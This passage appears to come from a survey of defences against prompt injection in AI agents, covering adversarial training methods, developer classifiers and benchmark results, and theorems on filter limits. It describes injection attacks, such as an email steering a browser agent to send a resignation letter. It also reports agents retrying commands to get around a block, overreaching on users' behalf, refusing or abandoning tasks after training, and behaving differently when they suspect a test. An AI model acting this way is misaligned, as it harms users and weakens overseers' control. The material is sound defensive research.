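The next table compares the three sources of training attacks. Each cell gives the worst-case attack success rate and, after the slash, benign utility on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. Without a defense, Qwen3-4B had a benign utility of 61.9% and Llama-3.1-8B had 40.2%.

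| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% / 54.6% | 47.5% / 60.8% | 20.0% / 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% / 49.5% | 12.5% / 53.6% | 2.5% / 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% / 29.9% | 27.5% / 25.8% | 10.0% / 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% / 15.5% | 20.0% / 16.5% | 5.0% / 29.9% |

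Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the most robust model in every row. PIPETTE's attacker also had the highest success rate in training, 70.5% on Qwen and 41.1% on Llama, so a high success rate is not a problem in itself. PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their size from that of their variety.

### Why training can make a model stop early

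Supervised fine-tuning on the older attackers' data cut Llama's benign utility from 40.21% to about 16%, or from 39 of the 97 tasks to 15 or 16. This drop makes the fine-tuned model's low attack success rates less impressive.

He and colleagues suggest that the supervised examples show the model the right actions but give it no feedback when it does something else. The model may then start refusing tasks or abandoning tool calls whenever harmless data contains a command. For example, it might stop work on a mailbox because Anna's email asks for slides by Friday.

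Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the model's own actions, but in its simplest form it gives one score for the whole task. Suppose the model tries six times to summarize a mailbox that contains a stranger's instruction to forward a document. In two runs it delivers the summary and ignores the stranger, which earns 1. In three runs it forwards the document, and in one it opens the mailbox, ignores the stranger and stops without writing anything. All four of these runs earn 0.

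The training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average of 1/3 from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.47. Every token in the two good runs gets an adjustment of about +1.4, and every token in the four bad runs gets about −0.7. The run that stopped early made one good decision and one bad one, but training discourages both equally. In the hijacked runs, it discourages opening the mailbox as strongly as forwarding the document. The model therefore can't learn from the score whether to be more careful or to keep working, and it can end up avoiding the steps that come before an attack. He and colleagues suggest this as a possible, unproven reason for the lost utility.

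PIPETTE's training of the defender changes two things. Before each action, the model writes out two checks: whether the latest tool output contains any instruction, and whether every planned tool call serves the user's task. A judge model rewards it for making these checks. The training also scores individual tokens, by asking how likely the same model would be to write each token y if it had received one of two extra notes:

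$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid \text{attacked input, note to ignore the injection})}{\pi(y\mid \text{attacked input, note to obey the injection})}$$

Suppose the model writes a token that begins a tool call to forward the document. The token has a probability of 0.01 with the note to ignore the injection and 0.9 with the note to obey it, so its score is log(0.01/0.9), or about −4.5. A token in the summary that is equally likely under both notes scores zero. PIPETTE subtracts the average score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the score for the whole run. SecOPD also scores tokens, but it removes the injection from the comparison model's input. PIPETTE keeps the injection there, so the comparison also covers how to use the harmless text around it.

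An experiment on Qwen3-4B added the parts one at a time and tested each version against the attack that forges the chat format:

| Training | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| One score per task | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With written checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With written checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

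One score per task was enough to stop most of these attacks. The written checks mainly helped the model finish the user's task despite an injection. The token scores mainly helped on clean data, where the gain was only four tasks.

### PIPETTE against other defences

With both parts, PIPETTE outperformed the trained defences He and colleagues compared it with. The search columns give attack success rates on the 40 AgentDojo cases, with about 250 attempts per case.

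| Model | Defence | Tree search | Genetic search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's instruction hierarchy | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
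| gpt-oss-20b | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE still somewhat reduces a model's ability to complete tasks under attack. Under the tree search, Qwen3.6-27B completed 87.5% of the users' tasks with PIPETTE, 95.0% with SecOPD and 97.5% with no defense. These figures include runs in which the agent also carried out the attacker's task, which happened more often without PIPETTE.

The attacks in this test were fairly weak. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, and its instructions contained nothing about PIPETTE. In SecPO's tests on other tasks, a genetic search with up to 800 attempts succeeded against SecOPD 86.7% of the time, compared with 30% here. The choice of cases partly offsets this weakness, because all 40 came from those in which a static attack had already hijacked undefended Qwen3-4B. PIPETTE trained its attacker only against the undefended model and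 never reran it on the hardened one, so training could not correct any weaknesses that the hardening introduced.

PIPETTE was also better than Prompt Guard, Meta's small detector, at keeping an agent useful during an attack. The two defences faced five static attacks on AgentDojo:

| Model | Defence | Average attack success rate | Average utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
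| Qwen3-4B | None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.5% | 33.1% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt Guard | 4.6% | 18.1% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 39.1% | 41.2% |

Prompt Guard's average combines very different results for different attacks. On Qwen3-4B it stopped almost every attack that openly overrode the user or forged the chat format, but two less blatant attacks still succeeded 20% and 31% of the time. When it flagged something, the software threw away the whole tool output, so the agent completed fewer of the users' tasks with Prompt Guard than with no defence.

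The written checks add little delay. On clean tasks, PIPETTE made Qwen3-4B between 0.5 seconds faster and 0.6 seconds slower per task, depending on the kind of work.

### The same attack through another channel

PIPETTE varies the strategy of an attack, but a model can also learn to resist a strategy only when it arrives through the same channel as in training. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) varied the channel, sending the same attack text as a follow-up message in the conversation, a retrieved document, a tool's output or a message from another agent.

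The model solved a school mathematics problem and then received text that pushed it towards a wrong answer. An attack succeeded if it changed a right answer to a wrong one. Across six versions of a model, saved at different points of training on follow-up messages, 18% of attacks in follow-up messages succeeded. The same attacks succeeded 53% of the time when they came in retrieved documents. Each figure is based on 960 attempts, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

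Models may give more weight to text that looks official. Attacks in follow-up messages succeeded against untrained Qwen2.5-3B 41.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for attacks in documents. But the text's layout and position in the input also differed between the two, so the experiment can't establish why the rates differ.

TRACER, the paper's training method, varies the channel during training. It rewards the model for keeping a correct answer when the new text is wrong and for correcting a mistake when the text is right, which discourages the model from ignoring documents altogether. Another loss term keeps the key steps of the model's reasoning close to those it wrote before the attack.

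After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on attacks in documents, 6.1% of such attacks succeeded, and its accuracy on clean problems stayed around 80%. However, about 26% of attacks in tool outputs and agent messages still succeeded. Training on tool outputs alone gave more even protection, with attack success rates between 15.0% and 20.2% in all four channels. Training on both documents and tool outputs gave the lowest average success rate, 13.9%, and reduced the rate for documents slightly further, to 5.2%.

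Mishra and colleagues built most of their attacks from templates. When they wrote attacks with the defence in mind, the success rate on documents rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, compared with 70.0% for the untrained model. Their models were also small and had no tools to misuse, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a mailbox assistant would perform. Even so, the results show why a developer who has tested an assistant only on emails should not assume that it will resist the same text in a calendar entry or on a web page.

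### Teaching a model to examine each instruction

Like PIPETTE, InstruCoT combines varied attacks with explicit reasoning, but it uses only supervised fine-tuning. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write injections that try to change the model's behaviour, extract private information or produce harmful text. Some are far from the application's purpose, while others stay within its field and topic and are harder to recognise. The researchers placed them in the user's message, in the data, in both, or alone in an otherwise empty input. Because both position and subject vary, the model cannot identify an injection from either.

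In each training example, the desired output starts with written reasoning in which the model lists every instruction in the input, judges whether each conflicts with the system prompt, and decides which to follow. Examples without an attack include the same kind of reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to find an attack every time it looks for one.

Removing the reasoning from InstruCoT's training reduced the share of indirect injections resisted from 93.4% to 60.1%, averaged over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These injections tried to change the model's behaviour. The gap was widest for an attack that moves gradually from the topic of the surrounding text to the attacker's request, which the models resisted 87.7% of the time with the reasoning and 15.1% without it. Chang and colleagues found no loss of quality in ordinary answers, but they did not measure whether agents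 could still complete tasks with tools.

All seven kinds of attack in the tests were written in advance, so it is unclear how well InstruCoT would resist an attacker who searches for one that works. The model also takes time to write out its reasoning before every answer. A more basic problem in the mailbox example is that InstruCoT checks instructions against the system prompt. An email assistant's system prompt will probably permit forwarding documents, so the stranger's request may not conflict with it. PIPETTE checks whether an action serves what this user asked for, which suits that case better.

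### Practising on a simulated web

Most training methods vary the attacks but keep the user's tasks fixed, and an agent learns nothing more from a task it always completes. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) changes both as a web agent improves. It uses a world model, which predicts the page that will appear after each click or entry, to avoid building a working website for every new task.

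Training has two stages. In the first, a model writes new tasks, and its reward depends on the share p of attempts in which the agent succeeds:

$$q(p)=1-2\,\left|\,p-\tfrac12\,\right|$$

A task earns a reward of 1 if the agent completes it half the time, 0.5 if the agent completes it three quarters of the time, and 0 if the agent always or never completes it. In the second stage, an attacker model adds one notice to a page during each task. The attacker earns a reward only if the agent fails a task that it completed without the notice, so the attacker gets no credit for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

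The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B this way and tested it on 150 form-filling tasks. They measured how many tasks it completed, not how often it obeyed the attacker:

| Agent | No attack | Attackers from training | Kimi-K3 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.9% | 48.1% | 23.0% |
| After the first stage | 79.3% | 54.3% | not tested |
| After both stages | 81.3% | 57.5% | 30.7% |

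Here adversarial training came with a gain in ordinary ability instead of a loss. Practice on better-chosen tasks probably explains much of that gain, since an agent that skipped the first stage scored only 76.7% without an attack. The first stage contained no injections, yet it also accounts for about two thirds of the improvement under attack. But the agent that skipped it did almost as well under attack, at 57.0%, so either kind of practice seems to help an agent keep to its task.

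Kimi-K3, a frontier model that took no part in the training, remained a far stronger attacker. With one notice per task, it cut the trained agent's completion rate from 81.3% to 30.7%. Some of the failed tasks may have been impossible, because the world model sometimes removed a required button when it drew the altered page. Hashmi and colleagues did not check whether each task could still be completed.

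They tested the agent from the first stage in a real browser, where a program checked the submitted forms. It succeeded on 44.4% of tasks, up from 25.6% before training, so the gain in ability was real, although the simulator had overstated the agent's success rate. They ran no attacks in the browser, so the evidence for greater robustness comes entirely from the simulator. There, a language model decided whether each task had succeeded, and it read the same altered pages as the agent.

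## How developers combine training and classifiers in deployed agents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run agents that read text from strangers, and they protect these agents by combining training with screening. Their research posts and system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models) describe much of how they do this and report how often attacks still succeed.

### How new attacks get into training

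*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach. The company's researchers continuously run adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini and use the results to harden later ones. Google also puts defences around the model. Kurakin and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash with these defences switched on.

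OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a cycle for Atlas, a browser with an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to find attacks. This attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. Outsiders can't read the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI has a better chance of finding a weakness first.

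In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks it finds, prioritizing those the current version fails to resist. It had released one such version to all Atlas users by December 2025. OpenAI also uses successful attacks to find where to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model, and it can add techniques it sees real attackers use. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the December update had measurably reduced successful injections.

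OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker, trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new kinds of attack. PIPETTE's attacker, by contrast, faced only an undefended model.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections, as it had trained every production model since GPT-5.3 on injections from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors. Training GPT-Red took as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, surely far more than the 288 processor-hours that SecPO's run on Llama took.

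An early version of GPT-Red found a direct injection that forges the model's private reasoning, much like the attack Ye and colleagues studied. The injection's success rate reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1, but is below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's ordinary ability or make it refuse legitimate requests more often.

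Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. During training, it places injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, according to a company post about its browser agent. An internal red team keeps attacking the company's products to find weaknesses that the training missed.

### What the classifiers read and what happens when they fire

Anthropic's browser agent passes all untrusted content through classifiers that check for injections in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. When a classifier detects an injection, the software adjusts Claude's behaviour, though the post describing the agent doesn't explain how.

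Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another agent, Claude Code, in much more detail. The agent writes and runs programs on a developer's computer and used to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with automatic checks. It has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

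The first check is an injection detector that scans web pages, files and other tool outputs. If it finds something suspicious, the software leaves the text in place and adds a warning for Claude to distrust the content and keep to the user's request, much as Task Shield does.

The second check comes before an action takes effect. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without approval, but a language model classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Like AlignmentCheck, it doesn't see tool outputs, but Anthropic also removes the agent's reasoning so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, putting the removed text back made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Leaving out the user's messages made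 it catch more of them, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

To save time, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. It reasons through the case and decides again only if it flagged the action.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
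| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 52 dangerous actions came from sessions in which Claude overreached while trying to help, so the 17% doesn't measure how often the classifier misses injections. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such overreach could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reasons for the misses still matter for injection. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

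In the mailbox example, this classifier should block the email to an outside address if the user asked only for a summary. But if the user had written "deal with today's mail", the classifier would have to decide whether that covers sending a document, and it tends to get such questions wrong.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the model and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the whole task.

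Developers can use new attacks to improve a classifier without retraining it. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the classifier again on attacks that Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both groups, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

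OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check called Auto-review. A second model judges certain commands that would run outside a restricted area of the computer. If it blocks one, the agent receives an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. This depends on the agent's cooperation. In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. These runs contained no injection, so they don't show how a hijacked agent would respond.

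Atlas also asks the user to confirm consequential actions such as purchases and emails, but a study commissioned by Anthropic gives reason to doubt how much such requests protect people. The study showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of the time. All the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. Even so, user approval is a weak last line of defence if the requests come often.

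### Attack rates with and without safeguards

The next table shows tests of agents with and without the protections around the model. Only the last two rows come from the same test, so readers can't use the table to rank the models.

| Agent | What the rate counts | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser | Successful attempts, 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
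| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser | Successful attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Successful attempts, 10 per scenario | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | Successful attempts, 10 per scenario | 0.09% | 0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures are from Anthropic's browser post. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 figures from those models' system cards. The last two rows come from Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired.

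The safeguards reduced the attack success rate in every row, but the size of the reduction varied. They cut the rate against Opus 4.8 by a factor of 63, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded against the protected Opus 4.6 in more than half the cases. The reduction also depends heavily on the version of the classifier. The safeguards in the first release of Anthropic's browser extension would have lowered the rate on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

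The 1.4% in the first row is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of environments where at least one attempt succeeded. The attacker was adaptive and had 100 attempts in each environment, so the share of environments could be far higher, about three quarters if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of the same model by the security company Gray Swan, which measured the share of cases where at least one attempt succeeded. That share was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

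How well a model resists prompt injection also depends on the type of work it does. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Anthropic's browser tests also seem to have become harder. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 on its own, compared with only 8.0% against the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier test. In the table that includes Opus 4.8, success rates decline with each model generation, from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6. The higher rate for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.5 is therefore more likely due to a stronger attacker than to a weaker model.

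Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with injections that aimed at fraud, stolen data or stolen passwords. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was 0.09%, which would be about 2 of 2,160 attempts across the three models. The test is good evidence that these models resist these attacks, but almost no evidence about the classifier, because so few attacks succeeded without it. More attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without auto-review, which prevented about 70% of them.

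The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7 and were not revised for any model in the test. The test also used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, which lacked the protections in OpenAI's and Anthropic's browser extensions. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Because the ten runs of each scenario are closely related, the zero is better treated as 0 of 72 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

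### The newest models

OpenAI tests its models' resistance to prompt injection with attacks from GPT-Red. Averaged over attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, which makes Astra's failure rate about 18 times lower. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections. OpenAI has stopped reporting two older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them.

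Astra was also tested against 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its public competitions in early 2026, in which people try to hijack agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards enabled and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't give a figure for Astra without the safeguards. The test was static because the attacks came from an existing collection.

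Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which attackers beat Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The 2.0% is hard to compare with Astra's 8.5%, because GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts is 20.0% in these results but 27.0% in OpenAI's card. That 7-point gap comes from some difference between the two tests, perhaps in the selection of attacks or the model's settings.

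The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing the system card, that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in a browser test with 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without its production safeguards, the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

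### People against automated attackers

Anthropic wrote in its browser post that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, which fits what Nasr and colleagues found in their competition. OpenAI has since reported the opposite for its automated attacker, GPT-Red. It rebuilt the environments of a public injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran in 2025. GPT-Red had not trained on any of them. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the human participants found one in 13%. OpenAI's post doesn't state how many attempts each side had, so it is unclear how much better GPT-Red is.

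GPT-Red also attacked a deployed agent, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office built by Andon Labs. It practised on a simulated copy, where it could watch the agent's tool calls, and then sent its attack to the real one. It got the agent to mark an expensive item down to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. This is a small case, but it confirms that an attacker who can practise on a good copy can succeed without feedback from the real agent.

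### Who chooses the attacker

In most of these tests the developer chose the attacker, the number of attempts, the tasks and the way of counting successes. Any of these choices can change the result severalfold. Opus 4.5's results, for example, ranged from 1.4% to 63%.

The figures are most useful for comparisons that hold those choices fixed, such as the same agent with and without a classifier, or two versions of a model against the same attacker. They can show that a weakness exists but not that none remains, because a stronger attacker might succeed where the developer's failed. They also don't predict how many users will lose a document. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about Sol's 3.77% failure rate, which measures attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in use.

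OpenAI's internal figures should be read with care because GPT-Red supplies attacks for both training and testing. SecOPD's results showed that a model that resists one attacker may still fail against another. OpenAI drew half of its jailbreak test prompts from an attacker not used in training, but its description of the internal injection tests mentions no such precaution. The Gray Swan results partly fill this gap because the attacks came from outside the company. Earlier cards offered less evidence. VentureBeat points out that the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, covered only known attacks on one part of the product.

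Testing is also harder because models increasingly identify situations as possible tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, did this in their output more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model handles a suspicious email more carefully because it has identified the mailbox as a possible test, its measured attack rate will be too low.

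### The argument over layers

Anthropic argues that the two checks in Claude Code are much harder to beat together than separately. An injection has to get past the detector and then make the agent take an action that a second model, which has never read the injection, considers safe and in line with the user's wishes. This is a better argument than multiplying the two miss rates, because it takes into account that the checks read different material, and models that read the same text tend to fail together.

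The detector and the classifier can still fail together if the attacker asks for something that the user's own request seems to allow. The detector has little reason to flag such a request, and the classifier may approve it because the user appears to have consented. Anthropic has since partly addressed this by adding a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to outside parties. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

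OpenAI compares injection to online fraud, which is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but expects that finding attacks early and fixing the weaknesses quickly will make successful attacks steadily more expensive. This works only if OpenAI finds each new kind of attack before the attack does much damage, and none of the published figures measure how often that happens.

Critics usually object to treating these defences as a reason to give an agent broad powers, rather than to the defences themselves. Brave, which makes a competing browser, has warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable to indirect injection (Fortune, 2025). Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, considers reinforcement learning only part of the defence against injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to reduce the harm an injection can do, since they may never be able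 to prevent every one (Tech Digest).

The developers concede much of this in their advice to users. OpenAI recommends keeping Atlas logged out of accounts that a task doesn't require, and giving it narrow instructions instead of asking it to read email and do whatever is needed. Anthropic advises against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

Agents can also do damage that an injection detector cannot catch. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

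Restricting an agent's access limits the harm from both mistakes and injections. Anthropic's documentation for agents it hosts warns that a model's behaviour is not a security control, and recommends allowing network connections only to the destinations a task requires, as Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports. But permission to connect to a destination does not limit what the agent does there. A mailbox assistant that can reach the mail server to send its user's reply can also send one of the user's documents to a stranger.

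## Whether a trained model or a filter could be secure in principle

OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. A guarantee is a different kind of claim from a low attack success rate. Let h(x + δ) be 1 if the assistant carries out the attacker's task when the attacker adds the text δ to the input x, and 0 if it doesn't. Then the two claims are about

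$$\text{guarantee: } h(x+\delta)=0 \text{ for every } \delta\in S \qquad\qquad \text{measured rate: } \Pr_{\delta\sim A}\,[\,h(x+\delta)=1\,]$$

where S is the set of all injections the guarantee covers, and A is the source of the injections in a test. Suppose 1,000 independent attempts from one source all fail. If the true success rate were 0.3%, a run of 1,000 failures would have only a 5% chance, so the rate for that source is probably lower. The test puts no limit on the success rate of an attacker who writes different emails, and that attacker needs only one that works.

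Three arguments conclude that trained models, filters or both can't provide the guarantee.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a theorem about filters, which doesn't apply to training the assistant itself. It rests on four premises:

1. The filter uses far less computation than the model it guards. Developers usually want this, because a large filter is slow and expensive.
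2. The filter has to let ordinary text through, and ordinary text is highly varied.
3. The filter's developer may query the model while training the filter, but the finished filter can't read the model's weights or activations.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but slow to solve, because each step of the solution depends on the one before and extra processors don't help.

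The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of ordinary text, G, there is a model and a source of attacks, G′, such that the attacks make the model produce harmful output and no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish them from ordinary text. The model can afford a computation that the filter can't, and the harmful request becomes visible only at the end of it. On ordinary text, the model almost always behaves like a normal one. If F(z) = 1 means that the filter blocks the text z, then

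$$\Big|\Pr_{z\sim G'}[F(z)=1]-\Pr_{z\sim G}[F(z)=1]\Big|\le \eta$$

where η approaches zero as the puzzles get harder. The first probability is the filter's true positive rate and the second is its false positive rate. A filter that flags 1% of ordinary emails would therefore catch only about 1% of these attacks. To catch 90% of them, it would have to block about 90% of ordinary mail.

Ball and colleagues focused on jailbreaks, but the published version of their work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), states that the result holds for any definition of harmful behaviour. The result should therefore also cover a mailbox assistant, if "harmful" is defined to mean that the assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email.

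The cryptographic premise is reasonable but unproven. The best-known time-lock puzzle relies on repeated squaring in modular arithmetic, and nobody has proved that it can't be solved faster without secret information. Quantum computers could break that version, though newer puzzles use problems that cryptographers expect to be hard for quantum computers too.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem proves only that some such model exists. The researchers built one for the proof, and in the 2025 version they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes too far in concluding that the results should hold for any filter-based system. A developer can't infer from the theorem that the filter on a particular mailbox assistant has such a weakness.

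Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body without access to a model's internals would need a filter that works for every model, and one counterexample is enough to rule that out. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on such a filter, but a weaker one against a company that filters inputs to its own model and can study how that model behaves. Ball and colleagues also point out that flaws that look artificial can turn out to matter. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million by exploiting a weakness in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed a theoretical edge case.

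The theorem also doesn't specify how much weaker the filter must be. If the puzzle takes t steps, the formal version covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion, t^0.9 is about a sixteenth of t and t^0.5 is a millionth of t. Ball and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters and guards much larger models. It is unclear whether the theorem covers a gap of that size.

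They conclude that filtering needs resources comparable to the model's, along with access to its internals. The theorem shows that much weaker filters can fail, but it doesn't prove that equally strong ones succeed. MELON uses the assistant's own model for its second run, so it is not weaker than the assistant, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks still defeated it. A filter as capable as the assistant may also be as easy to hijack. *ResumeShield* (2026) mentions recent work that raises this objection to using language models as detectors, because they also tend to follow instructions. The third premise does not apply to a classifier that reads the assistant's activations, even if the classifier uses very little computation.

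Ball and colleagues proved a separate theorem about filters that check a model's output. It applies even to filters with more computing power than the model, but only where harm is difficult to recognise. One of their examples is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise.

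Emailing a document is closer to the easy case, because a filter can read the recipient's address and the file name before the email is sent. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a reliable filter on actions, but such a filter still has to determine whether the user wanted to send that document to that address.

### When the user wants an instruction followed

Harm filters can't tell a legitimate request from an attack that uses the same words. A trained model, or any other defence, has the same problem if its input lacks the facts that distinguish the two.

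Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "do what my accountant's email asks". The accountant has emailed to ask for last year's invoices, and a stranger posing as the accountant has emailed asking for them to be sent to a different address. To a detector that reads each email separately, both are polite requests for documents. If nine in ten such requests are genuine and the detector has no other information, its lowest possible error rate is one in ten, which it achieves by allowing every request, including every attack.

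SQL avoids this problem because it has a grammar that lets a parser separate code from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion about filters in *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, comparing recognising a well-developed injection to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

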